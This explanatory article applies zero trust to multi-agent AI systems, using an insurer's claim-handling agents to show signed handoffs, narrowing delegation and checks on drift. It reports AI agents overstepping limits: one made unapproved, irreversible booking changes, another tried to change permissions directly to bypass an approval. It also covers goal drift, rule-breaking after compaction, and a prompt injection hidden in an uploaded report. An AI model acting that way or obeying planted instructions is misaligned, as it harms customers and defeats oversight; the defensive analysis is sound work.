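# Zero trust for AI agents: drift, schema enforcement and semantic checks at handoffs

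## What zero trust means and how it came to be applied to AI agents

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks every request for data or a service, regardless of where the user, device or program making the request sits on a network or whether it has passed a check before. Companies and governments developed the approach for office networks and cloud services, and in 2026 several security agencies and AI companies published guidance on applying it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a software loop, in which it plans, acts through tools such as a database query or a payment interface, and responds to the results.

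Most of zero trust applies well to AI agents. But agents send each other statements, such as "the customer is owed $4,300", as well as requests, and a security model designed to decide who may open which file does little to establish whether those statements are true.

### From the network perimeter to the single request

Before zero trust, most organisations defended a perimeter. A firewall separated the internal network from the internet, and people and machines that proved their identity on the way in could then reach a broad collection of systems. An attacker who got in, for example with a stolen password or an infected laptop, could also move from machine to machine with little resistance, which security engineers call lateral movement. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. They also point out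 that a perimeter firewall cannot protect remote workers or cloud services, which sit outside it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their document as Special Publication 800-207, and the later guidance on agents builds on it.

The ideas are much older than the document. The essay *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* traces them to 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege, the rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions the job needs. In the early 2000s the Jericho Forum, an industry group, argued that companies could no longer rely on a network perimeter. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, published the zero trust model under that name in 2010, and Google redesigned its own network along similar lines after Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign. By about 2015, according to the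 essay, every vendor claimed to sell zero trust. NIST's 2020 version had the advantage of being vendor-neutral.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions about each access request on a network assumed to be compromised. They develop this into seven tenets, which come down to about five principles. Location alone does not make a request trusted, so a request from head office has to meet the same requirements as one from a café. Access covers one resource at a time, so logging in to the mail server does not give access to anything else. Least privilege applies throughout, so a program that only reads invoices gets permission to read them but not to change or delete them. Verification continues after access begins, and a new kind of request or unusual behaviour can trigger a fresh check. Designers also assume a breach and plan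 as if an attacker were already on the network.

The definition calls for an access decision on each request, but the tenets allow access per session and in some cases accept a check made "sometime recently". The difference is small for a clerk who opens a dozen records a day, but larger for software that can send hundreds of messages in one session.

Two components do the work. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point carries out that decision by letting the request through or blocking it. Suppose a payroll clerk's laptop requests a salary record:

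1. The request reaches the enforcement point, which sits in front of the payroll database and forwards the request to the decision point.
2. The decision point weighs the evidence: how certain the clerk's identity is, whether the laptop has its security updates, the time of day, whether the clerk's recent behaviour fits the usual pattern, and the organisation's rules for salary records.
3. If the request passes, the decision point issues a credential for that session and configures the enforcement point to open the connection.
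4. The enforcement point monitors the connection, and closes it if the decision point withdraws its approval.

Where these checks are placed matters as much as having them. Rose and colleagues give the example of an airport, where passengers go through security once and then wait in a boarding area. Everyone there is considered safe because they all passed the same checkpoint. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens beyond it, so the remedy is to move the checks close to each resource and keep the zone behind each check small.

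### Agents as the new inside of the network

Developers often divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. A handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, result or instruction to another. Each handoff crosses a boundary, a point where data or authority passes between components and can be checked.

Without such checks, each agent accepts what the others send because it comes from inside the system, much as computers on the old office network accepted internal traffic. In February 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, applied zero trust principles to agents in *The Agentic Trust Framework*. Two weightier documents followed in May.

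One came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of the other three countries. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to plan on the assumption that they may behave unexpectedly. The agencies want organisations to bring agents under their existing frameworks, including zero trust and the NIST document, rather than create a separate discipline of AI security.

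In practice, a central policy decision point should verify an agent's identity and authority for every request while the system runs. ASD's ACSC and its partners use a hypothetical customer-support agent to show what can happen without these checks. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked once and stored, and the attacker moves laterally into the agents that handle billing and refunds, as earlier attackers moved between laptops.

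The agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on the handoffs between them. They suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (the agent that takes action), so that the agent exposed to outside documents isn't the one that can act on them.

The other document that month was a framework from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), gives two reasons for urgency. AI models have cut the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a working attack from months to hours, and agents choose their own tools and carry out multi-step operations. It warns that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions". Anthropic proposes giving agents cryptographic identities, permissions limited to one task, and memory that outsiders can't poison.

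The framework sorts its controls into three increasingly strict tiers. The announcement names them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), a summary by Pomerium, a company that sells access-control software, names them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. For permissions, the lowest tier gives an agent a fixed role and denies whatever the role doesn't expressly include. In the middle tier, the decision also depends on context such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. In the top tier, the system makes a new decision for every action. As Pomerium reports it, the framework also calls for isolation at the receiving end, so that each service, including one receiving a handoff, accepts connections only from the callers its policy names.

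All of this reflects an idea called least agency, which the security organisation OWASP has promoted. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits what it can do with that access and how often. jc-aiwiki's *zero trust for ai agents*, an anonymous reader's notes on the framework, gives the example of an agent that summarises email but has no right to send or delete any.

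*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* finds little new in the framework. It judges the security content competent but calls the history, which starts with a 1994 doctoral thesis and then jumps to 2020, "embarrassingly wrong". The essay treats least agency as least privilege extended to cases where the holder of the permissions can act by itself. The one design test it singles out as worth keeping is whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. Tedium deters an attacker's software less than it deters a person, because software doesn't get bored. The essay fairly objects that such software costs money to run, so tedium still deters attackers somewhat.

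### From authorised access to true statements

By the summer the discussion had moved on from access to action. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August, OpenAI starts by observing that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't settle what the agent may do there. In its example, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew an expiring subscription to a document-signing service so that the work can continue. Even if the vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, the renewal is outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. OpenAI concludes that authority should attach to the task, new commitments should need separate approval, and these controls have to hold even when the agent is mistaken.

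The guidance on agents extends zero trust, but it is still about permission. Classical zero trust governs who may access what, and the guidance adds rules on who may do what, and for which task. Neither establishes that an authorised party's statement is true. Rose and colleagues require communication to protect "integrity", but they mean that nobody altered the message in transit, so a false message can still meet the requirement.

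Verifying a sender's identity has never guaranteed that its message is correct, but it tells the recipient less about an agent's output than about conventional software's. Conventional software follows rules that its developers fixed in advance, so someone who knows that a message comes from the genuine tax calculator, running unmodified code, knows a lot about how the number in it was calculated. By contrast, ASD's ACSC and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, and that a language model at the limits of its knowledge tends to produce something plausible instead of stopping. A genuine, unmodified and fully authorised agent can therefore be wrong without any sign of it in its credentials.

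The 2026 documents do touch on the problem. In one scenario in the Five Eyes guidance, partial failures lead agents to invent outputs, which "downstream agents accept as true". The agencies advise operators to confirm the critical parts of an output against several sources and to have redundant agents check one another. This advice is sensible, but it takes up only two bullet points and includes no method or figure for how often such checks succeed. Anthropic's framework includes checks on the form of inputs and, a tier higher, "semantic filtering". Going by Pomerium's description, though, the input filters are meant to catch attacks and the output filters to stop data leaks, so neither is meant to catch accidental errors.

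### A water-damage claim and four ways to get it wrong

Suppose an insurer settles water-damage claims with three agents. A reader agent extracts the facts from the customer's documents, an assessor agent computes the payment, and a payment agent pays it. In this claim, a pipe has burst, the repair invoice is $4,800, and the policy has an excess (the part the customer bears) of $500. The insurer owes $4,800 − $500 = $4,300. The table shows the correct handoff from the assessor agent to the payment agent and four faulty variants. The variants are independent of one another, and the rest of the claim stays the same in each.

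| Handoff | Cause | Invoice | Excess | Payable | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | burst pipe | $4,800 | $500 | $4,300 | Nothing |
| Fault 1 | burst pipe | $4,800 | $500 | "about 4,300" | The amount is text, not a number |
| Fault 2 | burst pipe | $4,800 | $500 | $4,800 | The assessor did not deduct the excess |
| Fault 3 | burst pipe | $4,800 | $500 | $4,300 | The plumber's report describes a slow leak |
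| Fault 4 | burst pipe | $4,800 | $500 | $4,300 | An amendment had raised the excess to $1,000, so $3,800 is right |

All four faulty messages would pass a check of identity and authority. They come from the genuine assessor agent over a secure connection, and the assessor has permission to send assessments to the payment agent. Least privilege would limit the damage, for instance by requiring a person's approval for payments above $5,000. But any limit that allows a correct payment of $4,300 also allows the same payment in Fault 4, where it is $500 too much.

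Fault 1 can be spotted from the message's form alone, without considering what the message means. Spotting Fault 2 takes only the message and some arithmetic, because $4,800 less $500 isn't $4,800. Spotting Fault 3 requires opening the plumber's report, because the figures in the message all agree. Fault 3 may well matter more than the arithmetic error, because many policies cover a sudden burst and exclude a gradual leak.

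Opening the documents that the assessor cited doesn't reveal the error in Fault 4. The invoice comes to $4,800, the report describes a burst pipe, and the original policy gives an excess of $500. The assessor overlooked the amendment, so the message doesn't mention it, and $4,300 agrees with every cited source. To catch the error, a checker has to look for a document that the assessor should have cited.

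## Deciding what can go wrong: compromise, error and drift

In Fault 4 of the water-damage claim, the assessor agent overlooked an amendment and passed on a payment that was $500 too high. The message doesn't show why. An attacker who wants the extra money paid may control the assessor through an instruction hidden in a document that a customer uploaded. The assessor may simply have missed the amendment, as it will now and then. Or it may have searched for amendments on every claim when the insurer approved the agent, then gradually stopped over some months.

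An agent can go wrong through compromise, error or drift. Compromise means that an adversary controls or manipulates the agent, and error means an ordinary mistake. Drift is a gradual departure from the behaviour or goal that someone approved, and it can happen with or without an adversary. The symptoms overlap. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a monitoring framework for systems of agents, links an agent straying from its task to injected instructions, poisoned memory and hallucination. So a designer has to choose what to assume about an agent before any fault appears, and that choice affects how useful a check is.

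### What a check is worth under each assumption

Suppose a check catches 90% of the assessor's wrong amounts. If these are ordinary mistakes, about 10 in every 100 get through, and the insurer can budget for them.

A catch rate measured on honest mistakes gives very little assurance against an attacker, who can keep trying and can choose requests that are likely to pass. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing and nobody limits the attempts, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). An attacker who knows the rules needs fewer attempts. For example, if payments above $5,000 go to a person for approval, the attacker can ask for $4,900.

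A drifted assessor makes the same kind of error repeatedly, even though it isn't shaping its messages to pass the check. If it has stopped looking for amendments and the check doesn't cover them either, the check misses all of these errors rather than one in ten.

A compromise can also be hard to detect from audit logs. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and so gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent.

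Still, much goes wrong without an attacker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, judged in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that most of the risk to organisations came from models that were not capable enough, rather than from models that deceive strategically. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a case with no reported attacker, in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

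The directorate treats the gym case as specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. Such behaviour is hard to classify as either a mistake or an attack. Suppose the insurer's software returns every rejected assessment to the assessor with an instruction to retry until one passes. The assessor's working goal becomes producing a message that passes, and it will search for one much as an attacker would. A designer should treat an agent with unlimited retries as an adversary of that check, even if nobody has compromised it.

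### Four things that can drift

People use the word "drift" for several different changes, and they call for different responses.

| What drifts | What changes | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The objective that the agent's actions serve | The assessor favours quick settlements over correct ones |
| Behaviour | How the agent does the same job | The assessor stops searching for amendments |
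| Coordination | How agents divide and pass on work | The orchestrator sends hard claims to whichever agent queries them least |
| Permissions | What the agent may do | The assessor gains authority to make payments during a staff shortage and keeps it |

An agent's permissions can drift even when the agent itself doesn't change. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to log every change of identity and privilege and to audit the log for drift. This kind of drift is the easiest to find, since an administrator can compare the current permissions with the approved list line by line.

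An agent's goal is much harder to inspect. The prompt contains the goal the developer gave the agent, but it may now be pursuing a different one, so researchers have to infer the agent's current goal from its actions.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes reducing drift to a single number and distinguishes three kinds. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the original intent while its form stays valid, as when a financial analyst agent shifts from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. In coordination drift, agents work together less well. In behavioural drift, an agent develops strategies it did not use at the start.

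His Agent Stability Index takes an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline and compares later interactions with it in rolling windows of 50. It combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Rath averages them in four groups and weights the groups:

ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

The responses group covers whether the agent answers equivalent questions similarly, whether it reasons similarly and whether its confidence stays as well calibrated. Tool use covers which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what settings. Coordination includes how many messages a handoff takes and whether agents keep to their roles. Behavioural boundaries cover output length, new types of error and how often people have to step in.

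In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, drift set in after a median of 73 interactions. Task success was 50.6% in drifted systems against 87.3% in stable ones, and human interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These figures describe how Rath's model of agents behaves, not how deployed systems do, and the speed of the decline depends on what he built into the model. The paper's small p-values concern only differences within the simulation, so they don't show that deployed systems drift in the same way. Its limitations section confusingly mentions observation windows of 18 months, which exist only in simulated time.

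The paper also uses several thresholds. The median of 73 interactions is how long it took for the index to fall below 0.85. The formal test for drift requires a value below 0.75 in three consecutive windows. To classify a case as drift, Rath required a value below 0.70 for more than 100 interactions, and 0.70 is also the cut-off for the systems with 50.6% success. Because the two headline figures, 73 interactions and 50.6% success, use different thresholds, they do not show that success collapses after 73 interactions, even in the simulation.

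The weights also allow the index to miss a total loss of coordination. If coordination fell to zero while the other three groups stayed perfect, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, and the formal test finds drift only below 0.75. Since most of the measures reward consistency, an assessor that had ignored amendments since its first day could also score very well. The index is a decent list of things to log, but its thresholds need testing on real agents before anyone relies on them.

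### What experiments on running models found

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put real models in a simulated stock market. Each agent managed a portfolio with a goal set in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agent then received emails and news articles that pressed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch. The drift score is how much the share of the budget invested in line with the agent's goal falls under this pressure. An agent that invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% under pressure has a score of 0.2.

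All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted across 20 runs per setting. When the prompt stated the goal plainly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. Telling the agent more forcefully that this was its one and only goal removed most of the drift.

A harder version first gave the agent a temporary goal, then required it to switch back to its original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of words). In the hardest conditions, however, it was slightly slow to sell stocks it should have dropped.

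Arike and colleagues also investigated what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly shrank, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead filled the agent's own past replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. They also advise against using the test to compare later models, because it was already too easy for the best model they tested.

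The follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), supports that advice. They repeated the stock market experiment with models from 2025, running each model ten times. Every model kept to its goal under pressure for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations, except GPT-4o mini, which they had kept for comparison.

The newer models then took over for ten steps, starting from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had both done well on their own, continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, but in the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did. Most models did recover in a simulated emergency room.

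For handoffs, this matters more than the drift of any single agent. An agent that passes every test on its own can still go wrong because of what it receives. The experiment is limited because it tested pressure with a single drifted run by one weak model and handed over the whole history, which many handoffs don't do.

Sending the next agent a summary instead may help, but a summary can leave out a rule the agent must follow. Agent software routinely condenses the older part of a long history to save space, a step called compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still obey a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, after compaction. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in view. After compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The violation rate was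 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

Chen then swapped the summarisers. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of 15 episodes when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The agent was the same, so the increase came from the summariser. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for safety norms such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow without being told. Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, and longer ones lost fewer rules. Restating the rule after every compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

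One remedy Rath proposes in *Agent Drift* is to summarise an agent's history every 50 turns. On Chen's evidence, that could itself cause drift unless the rules stay outside the summary.

Agents also find some rules harder to keep than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule and 12 programming tasks, and planted code comments arguing against the rule. One rule was to favour speed and skip a repeated security check. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run, while Haiku 4.5 never broke it and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run of ten. With the opposite rule, to favour security, GPT-5 mini drifted far less. A rule that conflicts with a model's training apparently needs more protection than one that agrees with it, though three models and three pairs of values are a small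 sample.

Real agents also tend to decline less smoothly than the simulated ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear link to how full the model's memory was. An average over many such runs can decline gradually even if each failing run collapses suddenly, which is a problem for anyone who monitors drift by watching for a trend.

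### How errors pass between agents

The most widely used catalogue of failures among cooperating agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes MAST's three categories. System design issues include agents disobeying the task or their role. Inter-agent misalignment includes ignoring another agent's input or leaving the task. Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of results.

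The reported frequency of each category depends on the edition. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, from just over 200 records. *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of single modes because the percentages in the latest revision differ from those in earlier drafts. Figures to two decimal places are therefore too precise, but misalignment between agents accounts for roughly a third of failures. The Gradient Institute's second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites the same share.

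When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents built on three newer models, incorrect verification separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs but also in 50% of successful ones, so a bad check often does no harm, presumably because there was no error to catch.

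Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace, but in many handoffs, especially those between companies, the agents can't see each other's history. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of the MAST failure modes, including loss of the conversation history, don't arise in that setting. Others get worse, such as when a task's scope is distorted as one agent delegates it to another.

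The Gradient Institute's 2025 report uses a hypothetical factory to show how one agent's error can spread to others. A forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. Each of these three agents acts correctly on the number it received, so checking its work against its input would not reveal the error.

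Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure, one of six failure modes in their report. In an inter-agent communication failure, the message is accurate but the receiver misunderstands it. In their example, an electricity grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail, and a public relations agent then tells residents that power is back to normal. Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on similar models share a blind spot. Conformity bias leads agents to agree with one another's mistakes. An agent with a deficient theory of mind works from wrong assumptions about what the others know or intend. Mixed motives arise when each agent pursues its own target at the expense of the whole system.

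Most of the report's cases are invented, but some research supports the mechanisms. According to the 2026 report, Barrak studied a planner, an executor and a critic, and found that a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another of its cases, the agents reviewed one another's answers and the correct minority view lost.

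Better models will help, but perhaps not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as arguing that more capable models can't fix every kind of failure, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are good.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and each step independently succeeds 98% of the time. All 20 succeed with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about one job in three contains at least one error. If checks at the handoffs catch half of the errors and the agents correct them, each step becomes 99% reliable, and the probability that all 20 succeed rises to 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82. In a chain this long, even checks that miss half the errors reduce the share of jobs containing an error from about 33% to 18%.

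The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, which is often untrue of agents. If each step still succeeds 98% of the time but failures can be related in any way, the chance that all 20 steps succeed can be anywhere from 60% to 98%. It is 60% if no job contains more than one error, because the errors then spread over 20 × 2% = 40% of jobs. It is 98% if every error falls in the same 2% of jobs, for example because all the agents run on one model that can't read a certain kind of invoice.

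Shared weaknesses therefore increase the number of clean jobs, but they make the checks less effective. A checker that runs on the same model may fail on the same invoices, which would remove the improvement from 67% to 82% just where the insurer needs it.

The 98% reliability may also not hold throughout the job. Later steps often work from longer histories, and if reliability fell to 95% for the last ten steps, the chance of finishing all twenty without an error would be 0.98¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.49. Counting error-free jobs also doesn't measure how much damage a single error, such as the misread bar chart, can do.

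### Whether to assume drift everywhere

A sceptic could fairly say that "assume drift" is too vague to tell an engineer what to do. Rath needs several thresholds to say when drift has begun, and Menon and colleagues found almost no drift in newer models under ordinary pressure. Tracking 12 measures for every agent also takes a lot of instrumentation, and Rath's three remedies together added 23% to computing costs and 9% to completion time, even in his simulation.

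The objection applies to a general drift score for every agent, but not to the assumption itself, because operators can act on the assumption in specific ways that take little effort. They can restate the rules after each compaction for 47 tokens, state the goal forcefully in the prompt, and compare permissions with the approved list. They can also check a message against the original task without knowing how the agent went wrong. Drift is vague when there is no baseline, so the designer should write one down. For a claims assessor, the baseline could say that it searches for amendments on every claim, and give the correct answers to 50 old claims. If nobody can say what the approved behaviour was, nobody has really approved the agent, and it shouldn't be settling claims.

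How strongly a designer should assume compromise, error or drift depends on the agent. At the insurer, the reader agent opens documents from strangers, so the designer should assume that an attacker may control it. The assessor sees only what the reader sends, but a compromised reader can manipulate it through those messages. The assessor also makes mistakes, and it may drift if it carries its history from one claim to the next. Starting it afresh for each claim would remove much of the risk of drift. The payment agent has a simple job that leaves little room for judgement, but it can move money, so even a rare fault is expensive.

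## Authenticating each handoff and limiting the authority it carries

Before the payment agent sends anyone $4,300, it should verify who sent the request and whether that sender is allowed to make it. Ordinary code can check both without interpreting the assessment. The agent's language model shouldn't do these checks, because an attacker's well-worded message can mislead a model but can't make an invalid signature pass verification.

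OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks, includes this weakness as "insecure inter-agent communication". Microsoft summarises the entry as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents where authentication or integrity checks are weak. In its announcement of the list, OWASP (2025) claims that spoofed messages have already "misdirected entire clusters" of agents. OWASP names real incidents there for memory poisoning and rogue agents but none for this entry. The risk is plausible, but there is less public evidence for it than for those two.

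### An envelope for the water-damage claim

A handoff can carry its proof of origin and authority in an envelope, a set of fields separate from the assessment. Suppose a claims handler called Dana opened the water-damage claim, number 2291.

| Field | Value | What the payment agent's software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Assessor agent | The insurer has registered this agent and its public key |
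| Recipient | Payment agent | The message is meant for this agent |
| On behalf of | Dana, claims handler | The grant names the same person |
| Grant | One payment on claim 2291, up to $5,000, to the policyholder's account on file | The insurer's authorisation service signed the grant, and the payment fits it |
| Time | Issued 10:02, expires 10:07 | The message has not expired |
| Message number | A long random number | This number has not arrived before |
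| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the assessment | Computing it again gives the same code |
| Signature | Computed from all the fields above | It matches the assessor's public key |

The assessor signs the fingerprint with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes $4,300 to $9,300 on the way, the fingerprint no longer matches the assessment. If they also replace the fingerprint, the signature check fails. However, a valid signature shows only that the assessor's key was used. An attacker who copies the private key can sign as the assessor, and one who manipulates the assessor through a hidden instruction doesn't need the key, because the assessor will sign the resulting message.

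A signature also stays valid when a message is resent, so an attacker could record the genuine request and replay it to trigger a second $4,300 payment. The message number prevents this, and the expiry time means the payment agent has to remember each number for only five minutes.

Honest senders also repeat requests, for example when a reply gets lost. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* suggests that if the same authenticated caller repeats an identical access request, the system can return the original tracking number and create nothing new. The payment agent could likewise return the first receipt.

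The grant needs its own signature from a service that the assessor doesn't control. Otherwise, a compromised assessor could write itself a larger limit. Even a genuine grant may be out of date, for example if Dana closed the claim at 10:04, so the payment agent's software should also check with the policy decision point that the payment is allowed now.

The "on behalf of" field is there because many agents borrow a person's login. If the assessor worked under Dana's account, the log would show that Dana requested the payment, whether she did or not. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would instead always give the agent its own identity. When the agent does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, and the agent should be able to do only what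 both it and that person are allowed to do.

### Credentials that expire

A credential is whatever an agent presents to gain access, often a token, a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. If a token expires after five minutes, a thief who finds it in a log a week later can't use it.

Thakker advises against ever giving an agent a long-lived secret. He also recommends tying each token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. DPoP, an existing standard, also makes stolen tokens harder to use, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's account of a NIST post from August 2026. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

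A proxy can keep the credential away from the agent by attaching it to requests after they leave the agent. Thakker recommends combining this with short credential lifetimes, but he has seen several ways to get it wrong. Some teams leave a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens, in the agent's environment, where it is itself a long-lived secret. Others put one shared credential behind the proxy, so every agent looks the same in the logs. If the proxy attaches a credential to any request, a hijacked agent can also still do everything it could do before.

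### Delegation that can only narrow

Suppose Dana may order payments of up to $10,000 on any property claim, the assessor may request up to $5,000 on any claim, and the task is to settle claim 2291. The grant should contain only what all three allow:

grant = Dana's authority ∩ assessor's authority ∩ task

The assessor's grant is limited to a payment of up to $5,000 on claim 2291. If the assessor passes part of the task to another agent, the authorisation service compares the new grant with the old one and refuses anything wider, so no later agent in the chain can regain authority that an earlier step removed.

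At the last step, this rule would forbid every payment if it took the overlap of system permissions, because Dana has no access to the insurer's bank account and the payment agent does. The insurer's policy has to connect Dana's authority to order a payment with the payment agent's authority to carry it out.

Two extensions of OAuth, which many web services use to delegate access, cover part of this. According to Biometric Update, Token Exchange lets an agent act for a person under its own identity while recording both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests let it request permission for one action on one resource. An organisation still has to decide what to allow.

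Handoffs are harder to secure in long chains. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article by the access-control company Permit.io, warns that if agent A calls agent B, which calls service C, then C often sees only B's credential and not the limits the original user set. Permit.io sells a product in this area, but the point is sound. Transaction Tokens, which according to @IT are one of the mechanisms NIST points to, carry the authorisation context along the chain of calls.

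### The confused deputy

The payment agent can do something the agents before it can't, so an attacker has a reason to manipulate them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a party with little authority gets a more privileged one to act for it. At the insurer it could happen like this:

1. A customer uploads a plumber's report for claim 2291. Hidden text in it asks for a payment on claim 7710 to a new bank account.
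2. The reader agent can't pay anyone, but it copies the request into its summary.
3. The assessor treats the request as part of the job and sends the payment agent a correctly signed message asking for $3,900 on claim 7710.
4. The payment agent's software compares the message with the grant. The grant covers claim 2291 and the account on file, so the software refuses.
5. The assessor asks the authorisation service for a new grant. The service finds no task from Dana or anyone else to settle claim 7710, and refuses too.

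Without the grant, the payment agent would have checked its own permissions at step 4. Those permissions allow it to pay any claim up to $5,000 when the assessor asks, so it would have paid.

Narrowing the grant wouldn't have helped if the hidden text had been an instruction to pay $4,900 on claim 2291. The grant allows that payment, and a dishonest policyholder would benefit from having it sent to the account on file.

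An agent can also overreach without an attacker. Biometric Update's article describes a test of an assistant built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and the deadline was tomorrow, and within seconds the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. As a remedy, the article proposes a record that names the agent, the person, the resource and one permitted action. The record works only once and expires if unused.

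### NIST's tenets and the agent protocols

NIST asked for comments on agent identity in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and received more than 600 responses. These responses informed *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Harold Booth and three co-authors published on NIST's blog on 27 October 2026.

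Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes are higher. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try. The system should record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter.

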